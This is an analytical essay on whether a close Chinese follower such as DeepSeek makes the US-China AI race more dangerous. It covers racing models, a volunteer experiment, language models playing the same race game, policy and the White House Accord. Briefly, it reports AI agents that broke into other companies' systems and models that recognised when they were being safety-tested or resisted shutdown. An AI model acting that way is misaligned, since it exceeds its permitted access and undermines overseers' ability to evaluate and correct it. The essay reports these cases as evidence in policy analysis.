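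Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms also favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

### The leader waits and the follower runs

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races. The leader may race until the frontier is a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If the leader is already at the threshold, it can slow to the rate at which safety improves and let the follower draw level. When the firms are level, they race until they reach the threshold, then advance only as fast as safety improves. If they are moderately above the threshold, they pause together, but if safety is too far behind, they keep racing because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them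 exposed to the danger for too long.

In one of the paper's examples, the leader starts at the safety threshold, a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. Safety again advances at half racing speed, and the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle region. The leader slows to the speed of safety while the follower races, so they draw level after 0.2 units of time. Both then keep pace with safety, and no danger remains. By the paper's formula, slowing down is worth about 0.370 to the leader for each unit of its present profit, compared with 0.345 from racing. If the follower would keep racing after drawing level, slowing down is worth only 0.340, so the leader does better to race from the start.

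The size of the lead matters because waiting uses it up. In the proof of their main result, Fudenberg and Koh show that widening the gap never makes a leader stop if it would otherwise race. By their formula, the leader in this example has a reason to wait only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a larger lead, it races, because its advantage would shrink for longer before joint pacing began. A leader at the threshold waits for its rival regardless of the size of its lead only in the region above the upper limit.

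A second developer that is close but not level is therefore easier to wait for than one that is far behind. A leader can sensibly let a follower catch up if this takes a short time and both then hold back. But this kind of pacing ends in a tie, so an American leader would have to slow down while its Chinese rival continued at full speed, and accept losing its whole lead. Many American supporters of pacing favor a different policy, slowing down only as much as the lead allows. The model's units, like those of Armstrong's scale, can't be converted into months.

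The leader might lose less by waiting if the follower is copying it. The model gives both firms the same top speed, but the follower in Gan's companion paper slows down once the leader stops, so the leader would keep more of its advantage and profit while it waited.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies in which firms respond to past behavior. Two firms that are level at the safety threshold can pace until one breaks away, then race forever. With a limited hazard, the threat of permanent racing works exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to it. A developer too weak to race could not hold the leader to an agreement in this way, which is an argument for a strong second developer.

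### Capabilities that the rival cannot see

AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to the model by assuming that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time and earns profits and creates danger only once it is released. Under this assumption, a firm that stops pacing can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races.

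Pacing fails at any delay when the danger is low, and can survive any delay when the danger is above the upper limit. In between, it lasts only if the delay is short enough. With α, β and the speed of safety as before, the discount rate from the paper's example and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is only about 0.09, so firms that are less afraid of disaster need much faster news about each other.

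Companies can shorten the delay by revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories, such as staff of the research organisation METR. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open weights are of limited help because they reveal a model only when it is released, so a rival could watch every public release and still miss the start of a sprint.

The players in this model are firms that maximise profit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they do not model governments. A disaster costs their firms only future profits, so a government that also cared about its citizens' lives would be easier to persuade to pace. But governments may fear that a rival will use its lead to coerce or attack them, and the profit formula omits that fear. Checking what another state is building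 is also harder than inviting an evaluator into a company.

### Each would stop if the other did

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why such firms might keep going.

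In this model, two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and a stop is permanent. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will stop by the point at which a firm would rather stop than pull ahead of a rival that has stopped level with it. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

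Being able to see a rival stop limits the damage from competition, but having no rival is safer. Even with perfect information, a rival never makes the frontier stop earlier than it would for a monopolist, meaning a firm whose competitor has not started. In one example with moderately strong competition, the monopolist stops at a capability of about 1.9, while two active rivals continue to about 3.5. The hazard in that example implies a 44 percent chance of disaster along the way for the monopolist and 78 percent for the rivals.

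The outcome is worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware of the stop, keeps advancing and endangering both. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster is then certain. A shorter delay rules this out, although each firm would still prefer the other to stop first.

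Doubts about whether the rival is reckless do more harm. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may face a reckless opponent that never stops. When firms have little trust that the other is sensible, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both are sensible. When trust is moderate, sensible firms may stop together or race forever. When trust is high, a sensible firm is willing to stop first, and the chance that two such firms race forever falls as trust rises further.

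Better information can do harm when trust is limited. Faster news makes it less risky for a firm to keep racing until its rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for this confirmation, neither stops. In one example, each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is sensible. The danger is so great that they could still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is an endless race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below 0.56 units. If Washington and Beijing don't trust each other to respond, learning slightly more about each other could therefore fail to calm them, or make matters worse.

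These results change if the danger continues after development stops. When an existing system carries a permanent risk, stopping spares a firm only the risk that further development would add. If the risk is high but further development would not raise it, the firm has no reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh describe firms in this position as having "nothing left to lose". This problem does not arise in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where safety research eventually catches up and removes the danger.

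### Why the models disagree about closeness

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between pausing and racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong's model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than total defeat.

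In their case of well-informed enemies, a small advantage usually decides the race and the loser gets nothing. Under their formulas, two evenly matched states both race if loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, both may pause or both may race, depending on how much they trust each other. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

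Now suppose one state is ahead by 0.3, twice the advantage that a state gains by racing while its rival pauses. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it expects to win anyway. The follower pauses only if loss of control is at least 3.9 times as bad as victory is good. Otherwise it races, hoping to overtake a careful leader. In this example, a closer race makes it easier for both sides to pause together but makes the leader less likely to pause alone.

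In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a large lead can make the leader unwilling to wait. Roussel and colleagues' race has a finish, so a state that is far ahead can slow down and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete indefinitely and earn more for every day they stay ahead, so the leader loses by waiting.

The models also differ in whether developers can respond to each other, which they cannot do in Armstrong's and Gan's models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a close race leads firms to slow down because they watch each other and adjust. This works only if the danger is serious enough for both to prefer slowing down, and if they learn of cheating before the cheater has built a useful lead.

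Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so a follower just behind adds none. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that if followers also added danger, a firm that stopped would make the race safer for the remaining firms, which might then race for longer. DeepSeek and Moonshot do add danger when they publish capable models with weak safeguards, so these results probably understate the danger from a close follower.

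## Do people, companies and governments behave as the models predict?

The formal models assume that developers weigh danger against reward and choose whatever serves them best. Nobody can rerun the AI race without DeepSeek to test this, so the available evidence comes from an experiment in which volunteers played a simplified race, and from the record of what American companies and politicians have done since DeepSeek released R1.

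### Volunteers in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to act as a company developing a new technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also immediately earned more points, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize.

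Winners, including players who tied, could suffer a setback and lose all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers did not face this risk and kept the few points they had earned.

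As in Armstrong's model, even the smallest lead wins the race. Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each over nine rounds. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even in the 90 percent group. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points in that group but 61 in the 10 percent group, slightly more than if both always choose Safe.

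Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups chose Unsafe equally often. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict that person's moves, but it did not. They then added the 10 percent group, whose members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, so participants did respond to a large difference in risk but did not respond to a smaller one.

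Theory predicts that players respond much more sharply to risk than they actually do. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the game, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's main version predicts Unsafe play in 98 percent of moves when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and in 2 percent when it is 90 percent. The model comes close to the real data only when earnings have little influence on which strategies spread and players often try strategies at random.

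### Copying a rival and falling behind

The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient was 0.640 (p = 0.001), or 0.607 (p = 0.002) when the analysis accounted for each player's first move, so a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 percent of the time after a rival's Unsafe move.

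The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker, although the paper's title is based on it. Each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296), with a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The effect was not statistically significant when the analysis left out the first move (coefficient −0.238, p = 0.113).

Both figures apply only to players who had just chosen Safe and whose rival had also chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to the opposite effect, so those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that averages over all these situations, being ahead has a small positive effect, which is also not statistically significant.

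Even the finding about copying is weaker in the type of analysis that the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the coefficient for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks, or had drifted into taking them together.

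Pham and colleagues calculate from the experiment's data that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, so the experiment does not show that followers take most of the risk. Much of this gap follows from the game's rules, because players who start level get ahead by choosing Unsafe. In Armstrong's model, a leader can use its lead to be safer, but in the experiment the leader was often the player who had taken more risks.

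For the debate about DeepSeek, the experiment suggests that a rival's visible carelessness may matter more than how far behind it is. A follower that releases models with weak safeguards could lead other developers to lower their standards, even if it never threatened to take the lead. But every participant had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show whether adding a second developer increases risk. A setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who suffered it, while an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. People might take more care because others could be hurt, or less because most of the harm would fall on others.

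### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the human players had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. The models faced identical incentives, so payoffs alone cannot explain the differences between them.

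When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-loving instead of cautious, the share of Unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The models also differed in what their moves depended on. The rival's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's next move, as it did for people, while the distance between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the maximum risk, choosing Unsafe almost always when it was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

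Pham and colleagues then ran races with three, four and five players, using two of OpenAI's smaller models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16 percent of moves with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results neither confirm nor refute the prediction that each additional developer makes a race more dangerous.

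In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of moves when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that players who are behind take more risks. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position. When the prompt made GPT-5-nano risk-loving, the pattern reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe in 63 percent of moves, compared with 50 percent for players in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because players who often chose Unsafe moved into the lead, as the human winners had.

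It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. But it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The results are weak evidence of how a company's managers would behave.

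### What American developers did after R1

The most direct evidence that DeepSeek changed an American company's behaviour is a post by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, on the day Nvidia's shares fell. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* reports that he called R1 impressive for its price and welcomed the new competitor. He also wrote, "We will pull up some releases," according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. In the same post, he said that OpenAI would mostly continue with its existing research plans.

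DeepSeek clearly prompted this promise, but the promise was about product release dates, not the speed of research. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, releasing earlier can even help rivals trust each other, because new capabilities then stay hidden for less time. The danger is that the company releases earlier by cutting its tests.

Three months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The report drew on eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside. Outlets that retold the story disagreed about which rivals were responsible. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) pointed in particular to developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless'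 AI push* named the American companies Google, Meta and xAI.

American rivals are more likely than DeepSeek to be the main cause of the decline in testing time. City AM measures the decline from the six months that OpenAI allowed for testing GPT-4 in 2023, so some of it may have happened before R1 existed. OpenAI was also competing with several American companies for the same customers and investors. DeepSeek may have added to the pressure, but we can't tell how much from the timing alone. If OpenAI would have made the same cuts without DeepSeek, the case fits Armstrong's model, in which only the nearest of several equally hostile rivals matters.

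When Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, asked about the cuts, OpenAI referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

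That clause resembles the behaviour of the volunteers who chose Unsafe after their rival did. It depends on a rival's safeguards, whatever the rival's position in the race, so an American company could trigger it as easily as a Chinese one. Chinese developers could plausibly trigger it because some of their models, such as GLM-5.2, have very weak safeguards. But a clause is weaker evidence than a safeguard a company has actually dropped, because it shows only what the company is prepared to do.

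American companies have also published open weights, most recently Amazon with Ergo in December 2026. Chinese competition explains these releases more naturally than pressure from Anthropic's closed models does, because DeepSeek and Moonshot already supply customers who want to run or alter a model themselves. But a release as far behind the frontier as Ergo gives the leaders little reason to hurry, and is more likely to affect misuse than the race.

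The companies' record only partly supports the view that a close Chinese follower makes American developers take more risk. DeepSeek led OpenAI to move up some releases, but competition between American companies is a more likely explanation for the shorter tests, the most worrying change.

### China as an argument against regulation

The influence of Chinese competition is easier to see in politics, because politicians cite it as a reason for their policies. In November 2025, President Donald Trump wrote that excessive state regulation threatened American growth, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). He warned that China could "easily catch" the United States unless one federal standard replaced 50 sets of state rules.

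On 14 September 2026, Trump phoned Nvidia head Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that fears of AI taking over the world were "a hoax", and that people who criticised AI were helping those who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* discusses this call alongside a television interview Trump gave in November, after some heads of AI companies had called for slower development.

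CBS asked Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He replied that the risks were manageable and said "I don't mind guardrails", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But he rejected rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no guardrails. China has in fact had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, though they deal mainly with content.

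Trump argued in the same interview that the United States was in first place and could lose that place because of regulation. A leader can reasonably worry about being overtaken, but Trump did not say how large a lead would allow more caution. He and his adviser David Sacks have made this argument in different months, while the measured lag of Chinese models rose and fell. This fits what Qian heard in Washington and resembles Gan's contest formula, in which a wider lead barely reduces the leader's reason to hurry.

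Competition with China is only one of the administration's reasons for resisting regulation. On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. The published quotations from this part of the speech do not mention competition with China.

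News reports differ on one important word in that speech. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, which relies on White House press pool reports, quotes Trump as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) has "globalist regulation". "Robust regulation" would include strict American laws, whereas "globalist regulation" would mainly mean international rules, including any that the US and China might write together.

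### What safety rules would cost

The argument that China will win if the United States regulates AI depends on how much regulation slows American developers. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to calculate this in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which considers the safety bills then under discussion, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills would mostly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results to the government.

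Alexander estimated that such testing might cost a company $25 million, based on the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work. Training a model like GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more, and suggested a total of 1 percent. Alexander added perhaps another 1 percent for demands that might follow, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

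Alexander estimated that America then had ten times China's computing power, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. A 2 percent rise in training costs would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8. If a factor of ten gives a lead of one to two years, that reduction would shorten the lead by only three to six days. Alexander argued that selling advanced chips to China would shorten it far more. Some of the people who warned most loudly about safety rules supported those sales.

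The gap between the best models is now much smaller than one to two years, but losing a few days would still matter little to a leader that is three or four months ahead. This conclusion is less secure if the cost estimate is badly wrong. By the same conversion, a 20 percent rise in training costs would set the leader back one to two months, a large part of its present lead.

Tests also take time as well as computing power. If a law required six months of testing before release, as OpenAI allowed for GPT-4, an American company could finish a model before its Chinese rivals and still release it after them. The company could continue its research during the tests by training the next model and using the finished one internally. But it could lose customers, and with them some of the money for further research. Alexander's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that reporting rules and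 short evaluations would set the United States back too far, but it does not show that long tests or a deliberate slowdown would set it back only a little. Alexander noted that most people who want a pause want one that binds China too.

Some safety rules could even help the leader. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and good protection keeps out spies as well as criminals. Alexander also suggested that modest rules now might prevent a small AI disaster that would otherwise lead a frightened government to impose much heavier rules. American caution might also help people in China who want more attention to safety, since China is having its own debate about whether it can be cautious in a race.

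Alexander expected China to compete mainly through applications, such as robots, factories and weapons, where it could make up for weaker models. If so, rules that burden users of AI could harm the American position more than rules for developers. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires institutions that use AI in important decisions to assess its effects every year. These assessments would burden a hospital or small business more than safety tests would burden a company spending billions of dollars to train a model.

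### The White House Accord

Two weeks after the call about a hoax, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord of 29 September 2026, each company is to

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry;
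- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the safeguards;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, although the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards. Two companies could therefore both comply while testing their models quite differently.

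The signing shows that the fear of losing to China does not rule out every safeguard. Companies and government accepted outside audits. A year earlier, Alexander had listed such audits among the likely next demands of safety advocates and had expected them to cost very little. The accord contains no limit on the speed of development. This is roughly what the models of racing predict, since precautions that leave each company's place in the race unchanged are much easier to accept than a slower pace. It is weak confirmation, however, because the accord also followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. Those incidents gave the signatories a reason for better monitoring that was unrelated to China.

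In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because every laboratory would still gain as much from arriving early. Audits could reduce the danger by improving safety work, but if they made safety research more productive, the laboratories would race faster. Gan calculates that the extra speed would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

The accord also does little to show rivals what a company is building. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that competitors could learn about hidden progress through outside evaluators, but the accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. An auditor could know about a company's sudden advance without its American and Chinese competitors finding out.

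Its coverage is also narrow. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting, but neither signed. No Chinese developer is a party, so DeepSeek and Moonshot can release models without any of the four kinds of control. The text allows for its measures to become law later. That would make the audits compulsory for American companies, but each company could still develop as fast as possible unless the law also limited speed.

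## Does an open second developer turn rivalry into shared research?

A race can be slowed by a law that limits speed, or by making sure that nobody gains from finishing first. DeepSeek and Moonshot openly release the kind of models that the leading American developers keep closed. If every developer published all its discoveries, rivals would in effect be doing their research together.

### How complete openness would end the race

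In Gan's main case, the three laboratories race because each can improve its odds of winning the prize by arriving early, and doing so adds only a third as much danger as all three speeding up.

Suppose that every laboratory publishes each capability finding at once. All three then work from the same knowledge, so research that brings one laboratory's AI a month closer brings everyone's a month closer. The laboratory's odds of winning the prize stay at one in three, and its gain from the extra month shrinks from 2.75 to 0.25 percent. The added danger triples because all three speed up. Each laboratory therefore weighs the same gain against the same danger as it would when setting a common rule, and slows to the pace that rule would require.

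Much of the improvement comes from ending the contest for the prize. If the laboratories keep their findings private but speed no longer affects who wins, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent. Under complete openness, it is 6 percent. If the laboratories still compete for the prize but each takes into account the full danger of its own research, it is 33 percent.

Gan averages the laboratories' research, so in the model three laboratories that share everything advance no faster than one working alone. In practice, sharing findings saves each laboratory from repeating the others' experiments, so AI could advance faster for the same effort. The laboratories in the model would respond by doing less research, but companies with investors to satisfy might not.

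Gan names three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. One is delay, which gives the publisher a head start as long as the delay. By Gan's contest formula, a three-month head start raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 38.5 percent, so some of the rivalry returns.

Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights but keep their training data and training code private (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

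Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals. Gan's model leaves out what a foreign competitor would do with them. If American laboratories shared findings only with one another, they would have to keep them from China, and the race between the two countries would continue. If they published to everyone, the US government would have to accept that China learned whatever American companies knew.

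So far the openness is also one-sided, because DeepSeek publishes its best models while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed. The American companies can use DeepSeek's discoveries and still get ahead with their own, so they keep their reason to race.

### What DeepSeek published and who uses it

Most of the methods that DeepSeek has shared make AI cheaper to train or run. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *DeepSeek: Paradigm Shifts and Technical Evolution in Large AI Models*, single out four:

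- Multi-head latent attention compresses the model's working record of the text it has read, so long documents take up less memory.
- Mixture of experts divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word fragment. The idea is older than DeepSeek, which refined it. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time.
- Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several word fragments ahead instead of only the next one.
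- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains a model to reason. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average.

Other Chinese developers soon adopted these methods. Moonshot used latent attention in its Kimi K2 model in 2025, and Alibaba used GRPO to train Qwen3 to reason. Outsiders can't tell how much the leading American developers have borrowed, because they publish little about how they train their best models.

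American firms that build products are more open about their use of Chinese models. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy*, MacCarthy (2026) names Airbnb, which reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, along with the search company Perplexity, the delivery company DoorDash and the legal services firm Harvey. The maker of the programming tool Cursor built its coding model on top of a Chinese one, according to The Decoder.

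Use of Chinese open models grew quickly after R1. Their share of use on the marketplace OpenRouter rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 percent in 2025 (Shah, 2025, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*), and averaged about 13 percent over the year. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around among models, so these figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market.

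These firms are customers of Chinese developers rather than research partners, but their choices could still weaken the race by making leadership less profitable. In Gan's formula, the prize for leadership is half of what the laboratories have at stake. If cheap open models cut that share to a quarter, a racing laboratory would accept another month of delay if the month removed at least 4.5 percent of the hazard, down from 8.3 percent. The effect disappears if open models reduce everything else at stake by the same proportion as the prize, because the prize is then still half of the total.

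### Beijing's draft limits on exporting models

Chinese developers may not keep their models open. In mid-2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report analysed in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* Xi Jinping then seemed to support openness, urging a conference in Shanghai on 17 July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

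On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Developers would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The ranking test could cover many more models, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

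The draft is less strict on open models than these thresholds suggest. It would exempt technology that is already public and offer simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that cross-border research cooperation would also qualify for automatic licences, but warns that companies can't rely on these exceptions until the final rules appear. The controls were still a draft on 20 November, though a temporary requirement to register certain exports was already in force, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

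About a week after the draft appeared, Moonshot said it would publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, although that model is well above the size threshold. So the draft has not deterred every developer from open releases, but it gives officials a way to block them one model at a time. A consultant quoted in The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* thinks China's leaders prefer to keep the technology at home and sell access abroad. Alibaba already does this with its flagship. If others follow, foreigners could still use Chinese models but could no longer examine their weights, and most of the sharing described above would stop.

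### A joint laboratory

Sharing that depends on each company's business plan can end whenever the plan changes. Goldstein and Salib want the American and Chinese governments to commit to sharing. They propose a laboratory that combines parts of DeepSeek and OpenAI, with one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two countries would have equal control and split the profits equally as tax revenue.

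The plan works only if the joint laboratory is the best in the world. Both countries would then receive the most powerful AI at the same time, and neither would need to know much about weaker laboratories. Instead of inspecting every developer, the countries would only have to make sure that no secret project had overtaken the joint one.

The plan's greatest weakness is that the joint laboratory would have to outdo Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already have the strongest models and much of the best staff. Unless Washington forced those companies to join or to stop, they would probably stay ahead, and the race would continue despite the laboratory. Washington has little reason to force them if it believes the United States is winning.

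Equal access to the same model would not give the two countries equal power either. The United States has more chips, so it could run more copies. China might therefore see the arrangement as a way to make its disadvantage permanent. Engineers from both sides would also take home what they had learned, which would make it easier to start a secret national project.

Equal control could also produce deadlock at the worst time, for example if one side wanted to stop training a dangerous system and the other did not. Goldstein and Salib note that inspections under New START, the nuclear treaty they use as a precedent, broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. They conclude that the two countries should also reduce their other disputes, including the one over Taiwan, but the laboratory would then depend on the good relations it is supposed to help create.

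### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals could share safety research without sharing a laboratory, but some of that research also improves a model. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product, so a company that shares it gives away part of its advantage.

Tests are easier to share. A test of whether a model resists being switched off is a staged situation with a way to score the result, and it reveals almost nothing about how to build a stronger system. Methods for checking that a rival has kept an agreement are also safe to share, because each side wants the other to trust the methods. Tests of hacking and biological skills are harder to share, because the questions can point to dangerous knowledge and developers can train their models on them. Two countries could agree on a method for these tests and keep their questions secret.

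Open weights already allow some of this work without any agreement. UK AISI notes that some safety research, including its own, needs access to a model's weights. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested models from DeepSeek and the American company Meta, and found that some could recognise when they were undergoing a safety test, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). Chinese researchers can't study the leading American models in the same way, because those models are closed and their makers do not officially accept users in China.

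China's official AI safety body is not a close match for the British and American institutes. Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to those institutes in February 2025, a month after R1's release. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as a network of existing bodies that mainly represents China abroad and did not appear set up to test models itself. Joint testing would therefore also need the Chinese universities and private groups that do this work.

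### How careful Chinese developers are

Until recently, Chinese developers published very little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the models had safety results by the day they launched. No company had released a leading text model with published tests for all three dangers that worry researchers most: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

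The 3.6 percent figure makes the record look somewhat worse than it is. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis counted every size and version separately and did not extend a main model's results to its variants. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies. Some firms may have tested their models privately. DeepSeek says that it evaluates safety and stages attacks on its own models, but outsiders cannot check such a general statement.

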